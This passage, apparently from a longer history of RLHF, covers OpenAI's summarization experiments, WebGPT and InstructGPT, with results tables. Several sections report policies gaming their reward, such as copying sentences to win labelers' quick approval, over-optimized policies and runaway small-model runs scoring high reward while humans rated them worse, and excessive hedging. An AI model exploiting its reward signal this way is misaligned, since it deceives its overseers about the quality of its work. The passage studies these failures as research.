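| GPT-2 without further training | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The last row shows that labelers slightly preferred a program that only copies the first three sentences to the model. They also preferred those three sentences to the human-written summaries, 97% of the time for Reddit and 89% for news. The fourth row is therefore not good evidence that the model summarizes much better than people do.

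The model had learned to copy too. On Reddit, 71% of its sentences came word for word from the post, and on news, 98% came from the article. Unlike some summarizers of the time, it had no special mechanism for copying, and nobody had told it to copy. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the post that accompanied the paper, gives figures for comparing the model with the others. For the accuracy figures, the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind for claims that the source did not support.

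| Summaries | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 1% | 3% | not checked | not checked |
| GPT-2 without further training | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| RLHF alone | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

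Ziegler and colleagues call their models "smart copiers" because they did not always copy from the beginning of the text. On Reddit, 28% of the model's summaries began with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "okay". For news, the share fell from 78% to 1.4% when the article opened with a short tag and a colon. The human labels may explain little of this, though, because the untuned GPT-2 also skipped such openings. The researchers say they can't show that the reward model had learned anything beyond a preference for copying.

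The labelers' preferred model did not score highest on ROUGE. Among the models the researchers trained, the one with supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF scored highest, and the copying model scored below the one with supervised fine-tuning alone. The accuracy check gave some support to the labelers' choice.

### Accurate, or quick to check?

One explanation is that copying was the easiest way to produce an accurate summary. Labelers had instructions to mark down information that wasn't in the text, but the instructions did not mention copying. Untuned GPT-2 was accurate in only 6 of 30 summaries, so a set of four contained, on average, less than one accurate summary. When GPT-2 happened to copy a sentence, that summary was usually accurate and had a good chance of being chosen. The reward model learned to score copied sentences highly, so the policy copied more, and labelers then chose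 among summaries with even more copying.

On this account, the copying arose mostly because the model was too weak to paraphrase accurately. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged sentences in ways that made them false, much as in the boxing summary. Labelers who cared about accuracy were therefore right to prefer copied text, even if it was dull, to a fluent summary that was wrong.

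But labelers also rejected human-written summaries, which hardly copy at all. According to OpenAI, the researchers disagreed with the labelers and found these summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Their second explanation is that labelers wanted to work quickly and followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." A labeler can confirm in seconds that a sentence appears in an article, but checking a paraphrase requires reading and understanding both texts. If so, the policy had learned the labelers' shortcut, much as the 2018 Pong program had learned to hit the ball instead of scoring.

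Some of the human-written Reddit summaries were poor, which makes the Reddit figures weaker evidence of a shortcut. The posters wrote these summaries themselves, and the one for a long, emotional post about a singer reads in full "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A careful labeler might well prefer three sentences of the original post. The model's summaries also had to be at least 55 tokens long when labelers saw them, so labelers may have preferred them partly for their length, which the experiment didn't separate from copying. The news results are harder to explain this way, since labelers chose the article's first three sentences over the human summary for 89% of articles.

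The two explanations are compatible, and the run that began with supervised fine-tuning suggests that both problems were present. That model paraphrased at the start and mostly kept doing so, at least on Reddit. Training on 60,000 choices raised its accuracy only from 8 to 11 of 30 on Reddit and from 19 to 20 on news. Either the labels did not consistently penalize false paraphrases, or a reward model built from GPT-2 could not recognize them, or the policy could not write true ones. The experiment kept the model size and the labeling process fixed, so its results can't show which.

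Collecting more labels of the same kind did not reliably help. On Reddit posts, labelers preferred the model trained on 60,000 labels to one trained on 15,000 in 79% of cases, but preferred it to one trained on 30,000 in only 40%. On news articles, the figures were 47% and 62%. Since each model came from a single run, much of this variation may be chance.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality was the limiting factor, and that collecting the data during training had made it worse by leaving little time to check the labelers' work. They also blamed the task, because labelers often had to choose between a summary with a wrong name and one that missed the main point, and even the researchers frequently disagreed about such choices. They suggested asking people to describe or correct a fault instead, because people who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both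 exist.

The researchers' diagnosis is well supported where it concerns the labelers' preferences, because they could see that the labelers were rewarding something the researchers did not want. It is less certain that better labels alone would have made a model of this size paraphrase truthfully. For their next project, the researchers planned to collect labels in large batches, leaving time to check each batch before training on it.

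## What made summarization work in 2020?

In September 2020, a year after the copying result, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, including several of the same researchers, published a second attempt at summarization. They collected 64,832 comparisons, only slightly more than the 60,000 behind the main 2019 models. Labelers again preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones, but this time the researchers agreed with them. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with a researcher 77% of the time, while two researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

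### Posts that can't be summarized by copying

The training data came from Reddit, where posters often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The researchers started with about 3 million posts and removed duplicates, posts from forums that outsiders would find hard to follow, and posts about subjects such as suicide. They kept only posts of up to 512 tokens with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, partly because very short summaries were usually poor. This left 123,169 posts, roughly two thirds of them about relationships.

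News articles were the more common test for summarization, but copying their opening sentences works too well. Even the carefully trained labelers of 2020 gave the first three sentences of an article an average rating of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the human-written summary. The researchers checked a sample of 143 cases to see whether this was a mistake. In 20 of them, the labeler had rated the opening sentences at least 3 points higher than the human-written summary. Of those 20 summaries, 13 left out a key point, often because the writer assumed that readers had seen the headline, and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers had judged reasonably. Some of what had looked like a shortcut by labelers in 2019 was therefore probably a fair judgment of bad summaries, at least for news.

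The base models resembled GPT-3 and had 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned them on the posters' summaries, and labelers then compared pairs of summaries. As labels accumulated, the researchers trained four generations of reward models, on about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and finally 65,000 comparisons. The first labels covered summaries by posters and a supervised model, and later ones also covered summaries by policies trained against earlier reward models. In the final stage, PPO training, each policy generated a million summaries. This took about 320 GPU-days for the larger model, and labeling took people thousands of hours.

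### Better than the posters' own summaries

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the ones the posters wrote 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a supervised model ten times as large and about 70% for the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model.

Part of this result came from the length of the summaries. The RLHF models wrote summaries close to the 48-token limit, and a longer summary can include more of the post. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the labeler's choice from which models had written the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. When they set that logarithm to 0, to predict the choice between summaries of equal length, the larger model's figure fell to about 65%. Length accounted for about a third of the gap between the RLHF and supervised models of that size.

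Labelers also rated summaries individually. They gave 7 out of 7 to 45% of the larger RLHF model's summaries, 20% of those by the supervised model of the same size, and 23% of those written by the original posters. The RLHF models scored higher on accuracy and coherence, but they improved most in how much of the important information they covered.

The posters' summaries are easy to beat, because nobody paid or trained the posters to write them. In one post, a 20-year-old asks for advice before his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach, and mentions that he once had a girlfriend for three years without going on a date. He summarizes this as a first date after three years in a relationship, which a reader could easily misunderstand. The larger RLHF model's summary describes it as his first ever date and mentions that they are cycling there.

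Unlike in the 2019 work, RLHF did not lead the models to mostly copy from the posts. The researchers measured the share of each summary's word pairs that also appeared, in the same order, in the post. Between supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, this overlap fell from 49% to 46% for the larger model and rose from 49% to 53% for the smaller one. The 2019 paper counted whole copied sentences, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the increase in copying it reported was much larger.

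### From Reddit to news

The researchers then gave the Reddit models news articles to summarize, without any further training. Labelers rated the summaries out of 7.

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 1.3 billion, RLHF on Reddit | 166 | 4.86 |
| 6.7 billion, RLHF on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7 billion, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
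| Human-written | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, supervised on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The larger RLHF model scored almost as well as the model of the same size trained on news summaries, although its summaries were a little over half as long. It had learned something about summarizing that wasn't specific to relationship advice. It still scored well below simple copying, which benefited from producing much longer summaries.

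*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) found a similar pattern with GPT-4 as the judge. A model trained with PPO on Reddit posts won 8.5% of its comparisons on news articles, and a model fine-tuned on news won 10.5%. The gap was again small, but both rates were low.

### How far to push the reward

Stiennon and colleagues also measured over-optimization. They trained several policies against an earlier version of the reward model, each with a different KL coefficient β, and had labelers compare the policies' summaries with those written by the posters. As β fell from 0.10 to 0.07 and then 0.05, the average divergence from the starting model rose from 3.8 to 9.4 and then 19.

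Light optimization improved the summaries, but with more, the preference rate that the reward model predicted kept rising while the real one fell. Eventually, labelers liked the higher-scoring summaries less. One of the heavily optimized policies had a divergence of 250, compared with 18 and 14 for the final models. For a 48-token summary, a divergence of 18 means that training typically made each token about 1.5 times as probable. At 250, the factor is about 180.

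To compare the reward models with ROUGE, the researchers used a simpler method called best-of-N, which needs no reinforcement learning. The supervised model writes N summaries, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N pushes harder on the score. The divergence from the supervised model has an exact formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" tested best-of-N selection, which generates N summaries and keeps the one with the highest score, for N up to 2,048. When the score was ROUGE, a word-matching formula, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when it came from a reward model trained on human comparisons. The reward model could therefore take more optimization, but it also had a limit. Policies trained with PPO and best-of-N selection gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, although PPO moved further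 from the original model. This distance is measured by KL divergence, which is about 5.2 nats for best-of-N selection with N = 512.

### Six changes at once

Between the two projects, the researchers changed nearly every part of the process except the number of labels.

| What changed | 2019 | 2020 | Separate test in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | Yes |
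| Starting point | Usually GPT-2 without fine-tuning | A supervised summarizer | No |
| Texts | Reddit posts and news articles | Reddit posts, filtered by topic and summary length | No |
| Collection | Online | Batched | No |
| Labelers | Little checking during training | Trained and closely managed | No |
| Value network | Shared with the policy | Separate | Yes |

The cleanest test is of the value network, which estimates the final score for PPO. In 2019, this network shared its weights with the policy, and early in training its updates could damage what the policy had learned from text. With separate networks, PPO reached a clearly higher reward. But the researchers measured only the reward, so the test doesn't show how much this change improved human ratings.

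"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" tested the effect of model size most thoroughly on the reward model. It compared seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, going from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 used in 2019 to a 6.7-billion-parameter model would add about 5.6 points. Getting the same gain from more comparisons alone would take about 34 times as many, if the trend continued far beyond the range tested.

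The 2019 models had often made summaries false by swapping names, so it matters whether a reward model can detect such errors. When the researchers reversed the roles of the people in a summary, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher 93% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter one 97%. Size made more difference on posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. When the researchers added the irrelevant question "What should I do?" to the end of a summary, the smaller model scored the altered version higher in about two thirds of cases, and the larger one in about a quarter. But the larger model did worse on another test, often scoring a post's title repeated twice higher than the title alone.

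Size can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller 2020 policy also worked well and was less than twice as large as GPT-2. But its pretraining text also included books, Wikipedia and a much broader collection of web pages, so the base model may have differed in quality from GPT-2 by more than the parameter count suggests.

The 2019 paper contains a partial test of the supervised start. Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned one model on example summaries before RLHF, and it copied far less than the model trained with RLHF alone. The supervised start therefore probably explains most of why copying disappeared. It doesn't explain the improvement in quality, because most of the fine-tuned model's Reddit summaries were still inaccurate.

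The effects of filtering the posts, collecting in batches and managing the labelers are harder to separate. When the researchers discarded low-confidence labels, or labels from people who agreed with the researchers less often, the reward model usually got worse, so even doubtful labels were worth keeping at the quality they had reached. They did not train a 2020 model on labels collected the 2019 way, which would have tested whether the change in labeling caused the improvement.

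Stiennon and colleagues also did not compare their RLHF models with supervised models trained on more example summaries. The supervised models they tested had learned from summaries that posters happened to write, while the RLHF models had the benefit of thousands of hours of paid work. The researchers acknowledged that a fair test would put the same effort into writing good summaries for supervised training, but said they could not afford it.

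### The same labels with other models

OpenAI released its labels, so other researchers could train different models on them. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used Pythia, a family of open base models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They followed the 2020 recipe as closely as they could, including the supervised start and the filtered posts, and ran it four times at each size. They used GPT-3.5 instead of people to judge the summaries.

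Larger reward models predicted human choices more accurately, with accuracy rising from 63% to 67% to 69%. Their agreement with GPT-3.5 rose far more, from about 40% of comparisons, which is worse than chance, to 73% and 77%. Both larger policy sizes did better than the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released, and GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries of the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy to the posters' own nearly 80% of the time. The PPO models beat the supervised ones at every summary length, so their advantage did not come from length alone.

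Two of the four runs with the smallest model failed. The policies moved far from their starting point, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and ran whole sentences together without spaces. They scored a higher reward than the other runs, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the posters' less than 20% of the time. Good labels and a supervised start were therefore not enough to make training reliable with a model only slightly larger than the one from 2019. Size may not be the only cause, though, because Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for every model, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had tuned it for each size.

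The reproduction also showed that a policy could succeed without human comparisons of its own summaries, at least when existing comparisons covered many kinds of summaries. Nobody had compared any of Pythia's summaries, but reward models trained on judgments of summaries from OpenAI's models still worked for the larger Pythia policies.

Much of what the tuned models could do seems to have come from pretraining. Huang and colleagues went through the tuned models' summaries token by token and found that the untuned model would usually have chosen the same next token. The tuned models differed mainly in how they began their summaries and in stopping at the end instead of rambling on.

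More recent work still uses the summarization task, mostly with language models as judges. In *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025), GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's summaries to those of the supervised version 70% of the time for Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters and 68% for Llama 2 with 7 billion. The gain from RLHF was thus about the same for both, but these figures don't measure which of the two wrote better summaries.

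Other experiments suggest that the 2020 algorithm could be improved. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a way to correct the reward model as the policy moves away from the summaries people compared. The method beat ordinary PPO on summarization with both Pythia and the newer Qwen 2.5 models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) tests a new training method on the Reddit task too.

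Small models can still fail much as the 2024 Pythia runs did. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model trained on conversations began repeating high-reward tokens when its reward model had overfitted. The researchers avoided this by using a version of the reward model trained for only one pass through the comparisons.

The reproductions by Huang and colleagues give the best evidence that a stronger base model helped, because they used the same labels at every model size. Since the labels didn't vary, the reproductions can't show how much the better labels of 2020 contributed.

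### Summarizing whole novels

A labeler can read a Reddit post in a minute or two. In their 2021 project on novels, Wu and colleagues found that labelers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it. In the time spent on the project's roughly 100,000 labels, labelers could have read and summarized at most 2,000 books.

The researchers therefore divided each book into a tree of small tasks:

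1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, and the model summarizes each in at most 128 tokens.
2. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarizes them together.
3. The program joins the new summaries in turn, and this continues until one summary covers the whole book.

A typical book had about 200 passages and 20 second-level tasks. The same model wrote the summaries at every level, and it also received the preceding summaries from that level as context for the story so far. Labelers judged a summary by reading only the text that the model had received for that task. At the higher levels, they read other summaries instead of a hundred pages of the novel.

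The training followed the 2020 recipe, with models from the GPT-3 family and many of the same labelers. The researchers began with passages from the opening of each book and moved up the tree once the model could summarize those passages. They told labelers to judge how well a summary used its length, and length no longer gave summaries a noticeable advantage. They also restarted reinforcement learning from a supervised model in each round, because continuing from the previous policy made the summaries monotonous. At one point, the model kept starting summaries by saying that some character "reflects".

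The project ran the test that Stiennon and colleagues had been unable to afford. The researchers trained one version of a 6-billion-parameter model on 10,000 example summaries of passages at the bottom of the tree, and another on 5,000 examples and 5,000 comparisons. The two did about equally well. With twice as much data, the version trained on both kinds was clearly better than the one trained on examples alone. Comparisons were also faster to collect, at 1.8 minutes each instead of 6.5 for an example. So poor example summaries were probably not the only reason RLHF did better in 2020, although here its advantage appeared only once the model had seen enough good ones.

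For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020, which were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's out of 7. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, received a 6 for more than 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%, but its average score was far below that of the human summaries. RLHF clearly improved on supervised training at 175 billion parameters, but the improvement was smaller at 6 billion.

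Many summaries read like lists of events and missed the larger story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Others contained errors because the model processed only a small part of the book at a time. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for another's hand for a dance, but the summary described a marriage proposal.

Training on the upper levels of the tree did not fix this. Models trained only on the first section of each book, plus one task that combined that section's summaries, did about as well on whole books as models trained on the entire tree, and the last 175-billion-parameter model was worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues had no firm explanation and couldn't rule out a programming error. They did find that labelers agreed less when the summaries they read were less coherent, so weak summaries at the bottom of the tree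 also made the labels above them less reliable.

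## How did InstructGPT extend the method to any written instruction?

The summarization models could do only one task. Using the same method for translations or advertising copy would have required collecting new comparisons and training another model. For a single model to follow any written instruction, OpenAI needed a base model that could attempt almost any task in text and a large supply of realistic requests to train it on. GPT-3 was the base model, and its customers supplied most of the requests.

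### GPT-3 and its customers

OpenAI opened its API to the public in June 2020. OpenAI (2020) described it as a "text in, text out" interface that people could try on almost any task in English. A user sends text, and the model returns a continuation meant to match its pattern. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, only customers OpenAI approved could use the API at first, it was free for two months, and firms such as Reddit and Quizlet had tried it before the launch. Three months later, when OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, OpenAI (2020) reported that tens of thousands of people had applied. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that more than 300 applications were using the model, which was producing 4.5 billion words a day.

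Because GPT-3 continues text, customers had to write the beginning of a document in which the answer would come next. Ouyang and colleagues give made-up examples in the style of real prompts. In one, the user writes that a second grader asked what a passage means, pastes in the passage, and ends with "I rephrased it for him in plain terms that a second grader could understand:" so that GPT-3 will fill in the rest. With InstructGPT, the user could just write "Summarize this for a second-grade student".

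Finding a good prompt took some skill. To give GPT-3 a fair chance in their tests, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text that would get it to follow instructions when placed before a request. The tests used the best text they found, which included worked examples. Researchers call a prompt with such examples "few-shot" and one without them "zero-shot".

OpenAI's customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions because it did not follow them, so labelers wrote the first set. Some of their prompts were tasks they made up, some were instructions followed by several example questions and answers, and others were based on uses that people had described when they applied for access to the API. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on labelers' answers to these prompts. It released the result as a test version in January 2021, and customers then began sending instructions to that version.

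Most of the prompts used for InstructGPT came from people who tried this early model in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models. They saw a notice that OpenAI could use their prompts for training. The researchers did not use requests from customers' finished products. They removed near-duplicates, took at most about 200 prompts per customer, and filtered personal information out of the training set. They also used some customers' prompts only for testing.

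These prompts were very different from the tasks in earlier RLHF projects. About 46% asked the model to generate text such as a story or an advertisement, 12% were general questions, 11% asked for ideas and 8% were conversations. Only 4% asked for a summary. The prompts did not represent what everyone might want from a language model, because the customers had come from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's employees and about 96% of the data was in English.

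### Answering questions with a web browser

A labeler can check a summary against the original text, but may need hours of research to check an answer to an open-ended question about physics or history. In December 2021, three months before the InstructGPT paper, Nakano and colleagues introduced WebGPT to address this problem. It searched the web and cited passages to support its answers, so labelers could check its claims against those passages.

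Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. WebGPT answered each one in a series of steps:

1. The model receives the question and a text description of the browser, including part of the current page and a summary of its past actions.
2. It writes one command, such as a search on Bing, a click on a link, a scroll, or a quotation from the page.
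3. The program carries out the command and gives the model a new description. If the command was a quotation, the program saves the passage as a reference.
4. When the model stops browsing or reaches a limit, it receives the question and the saved passages and writes an answer.

The program removed Reddit and Quora from the search results so that the model could not copy other people's answers to the same question.

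GPT-3 had not been trained on these commands, so the researchers first recorded people using the browser to answer questions. They collected 6,209 of these demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, for a total of roughly 5,100 hours. The researchers trained the final reward models on about 16,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation.

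They then used the reward model for PPO and for best-of-N selection, which keeps only the highest-scoring of N attempts. With the 175-billion-parameter model, labelers preferred the best of 64 answers 68% of the time over an answer from a model trained only on demonstrations. For PPO the figure was 58%, and adding PPO to best-of-64 brought little benefit. Nakano and colleagues suggest that 64 attempts let the model visit many more websites and choose among them afterwards. The reward model had also trained mostly on answers from models that had not been through PPO, so PPO may have been more likely to exploit its errors.

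WebGPT's best results therefore came from human comparisons without any reinforcement learning. Labelers preferred its answers to those written by the human demonstrators 56% of the time. This suggests that the comparisons helped it go beyond imitation, although a model can sometimes beat the people it imitates by making fewer random mistakes. The researchers also tested WebGPT against the most popular answers on Reddit, after removing its citations and hiring new labelers, who received only brief instructions. WebGPT won 69% of these comparisons, while an earlier system had won 23% against such answers.

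WebGPT did less well on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time but both true and informative only 54% of the time. That was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. Asked whether a wish made in a dream will succeed, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT sometimes quoted very unreliable websites, and they warned that their method rewards a model for choosing passages that labelers will find convincing, even if the passages misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

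### Demonstrations and rankings for InstructGPT

InstructGPT, which had no browser, was trained in the same three stages as the 2020 summarizer, but with a different set of prompts at each stage. About 40 labelers wrote the example answers and ranked the models' outputs.

| Training stage | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | Total | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | An example answer |
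| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The supervised data was less varied than the first total suggests. For some instructions, a labeler wrote several question-and-answer pairs, and the researchers made multiple training prompts by showing different pairs each time. The example answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens for labelers' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts.

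Ouyang and colleagues trained the supervised comparison model on these answers 16 times. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting answers it had not seen, which is normally a reason to stop, but they continued because labelers' ratings kept improving. They chose the final version by its reward model score, which predicted labelers' preferences better than prediction error did.

For the second stage, labelers ranked several answers to the same prompt, mostly from supervised models and some from earlier PPO policies. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The 33,207 rankings therefore gave somewhere between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus ties, which the researchers discarded. Stiennon and colleagues had trained on about 65,000 pairs in 2020. The loss for one ranking is the average over its pairs:

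loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the better answer in a pair and y_l is the worse one. Suppose a labeler ranks four answers A, B, C and D from best to worst, and the reward model scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. All six pairs are in the right order, and the loss is 0.21. If the model instead scores B 0 and C 1, only that pair is in the wrong order, but the loss rises to 0.37. Training then raises B's score relative to C's.

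Ranking nine answers to a prompt produces 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. At first, the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, so the reward model trained on the same answer in up to eight separate updates and overfitted within a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt in one update. This also reduced computation, because the model needed to score each answer only once, rather than once for every pair it appeared in.

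OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, but used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them. Training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was sometimes unstable, and PPO would have required much more computation with one. During PPO, each policy generated 256,000 answers, or about eight for every prompt. The KL coefficient β was 0.02.

### Mixing pretraining text into PPO

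After PPO, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of language ability. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that it would discourage companies from using the method. Their remedy was to keep training the policy on some of GPT-3's original text during PPO. The full objective, which training tries to maximize, became

average of [r(x, y) − β log (π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(t)

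The first average is the usual reward with its KL penalty, measured from the supervised model π_SFT. In the second, t is a piece of pretraining text, and log π(t) increases when the policy predicts that text better. The researchers set γ, the weight on the second average, to 27.8 and used eight pieces of pretraining text for every answer the policy wrote. The name InstructGPT normally refers to models trained with this mixture.

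The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuAD 2.0 contains questions about a passage, DROP contains questions that often require arithmetic, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a scene.

| Test | Examples in prompt | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
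| SQuAD 2.0 | No | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

When the prompt contained examples, the mixture recovered all of the loss on SQuAD and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, it raised the model's score above GPT-3's. Without examples, the DROP score barely recovered. The model with only supervised fine-tuning already showed most of that loss, so PPO probably wasn't the main cause.

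A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers raised β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, but the scores on SQuAD and DROP still didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. One likely reason is that the KL penalty only measures how the policy answers customers' prompts, so it does little to protect skills those prompts rarely require.

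### How often labelers preferred InstructGPT

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 percentage points) on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred it 71% of the time (±4 points) when GPT-3 was given the few-shot text before each request. Labelers even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

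The test prompts gave InstructGPT an advantage, because customers had written them for an earlier InstructGPT model. The researchers therefore repeated the test with prompts customers had written for GPT-3, and the results changed little. They also hired labelers who had not worked on the training data, and these labelers preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original ones did.

InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at keeping to explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, labelers found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

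Supervised fine-tuning accounted for a large part of the improvement. Labelers ranked the supervised model above GPT-3, with or without the few-shot text, and below InstructGPT. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the supervised model of the same size 73% of the time. Under the comparison formula, the 85% preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 corresponds to a score gap of 1.7, and the 73% preference over the supervised model corresponds to a gap of 1.0. The remaining 0.7, or about two fifths of the total, is a rough estimate of the gain from supervised fine-tuning.

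The true share may be somewhat higher. Two other fine-tuned models in the study did better than plain GPT-3 but won only 27% and 30% of their comparisons with the supervised model. Plain GPT-3 would presumably have won even fewer, which would put the supervised model ahead of it by at least 0.9. About half of the gain is a reasonable but rough estimate, because the results aren't fully consistent with a single scale. Labelers ranked the supervised model above few-shot GPT-3, yet they preferred InstructGPT slightly more often over the supervised model than over few-shot GPT-3.

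The other half may not all be due to learning from comparisons. Customers wrote only 11% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning, but 80% of those for the reward model and all of those for PPO. The later stages therefore trained on requests much more like the ones in the test. Training a supervised model on an equally large set of customer prompts with example answers would have shown how much this mattered, but the researchers did not do this.

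### Truthfulness, toxicity and unfamiliar requests

In their introduction, Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. In their results section, they more cautiously describe the improvements as "small but significant" when people judged the answers, and the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. Automatic scoring had shown much larger gains, from 25% to 69% for the largest models with one type of prompt, but in their acknowledgements the researchers thank two colleagues for pointing out that these scores exaggerated the improvement.

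To test toxicity, the researchers had the models complete sentences that often began offensively, and a program scored the toxicity of each result from 0 to 1. With no instruction, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and InstructGPT scored about the same, at 0.231 and 0.234. With an instruction to be polite and respectful, GPT-3 stayed at 0.233 but InstructGPT fell to 0.196. With an instruction to be biased and offensive, GPT-3 rose to 0.285 and InstructGPT to 0.400. InstructGPT followed both polite and offensive instructions more closely than GPT-3 did. During training, the researchers had told labelers to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and avoiding harm. On two tests of social bias, InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3.

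Some of what InstructGPT learned carried over to requests that were rare in its training data. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote one in French, while GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. InstructGPT also answered questions about computer code more reliably than GPT-3. The researchers had picked these prompts to illustrate the point and did not measure how often such requests succeeded. John Schulman, one of the paper's authors, later described the same effect to Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, saying that a model fine-tuned only on English will usually answer Spanish questions sensibly and in Spanish.

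InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. When they asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately, then listed some possibilities. The researchers suspected that it hedged because they had told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. As in the Atari games, the policy had learned to exaggerate what labelers were trying to encourage.

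### Less than 2% of GPT-3's computing

The paper measures computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion calculations per second.

| Training, 175 billion parameters | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO with pretraining text | 60 | 1.6% |

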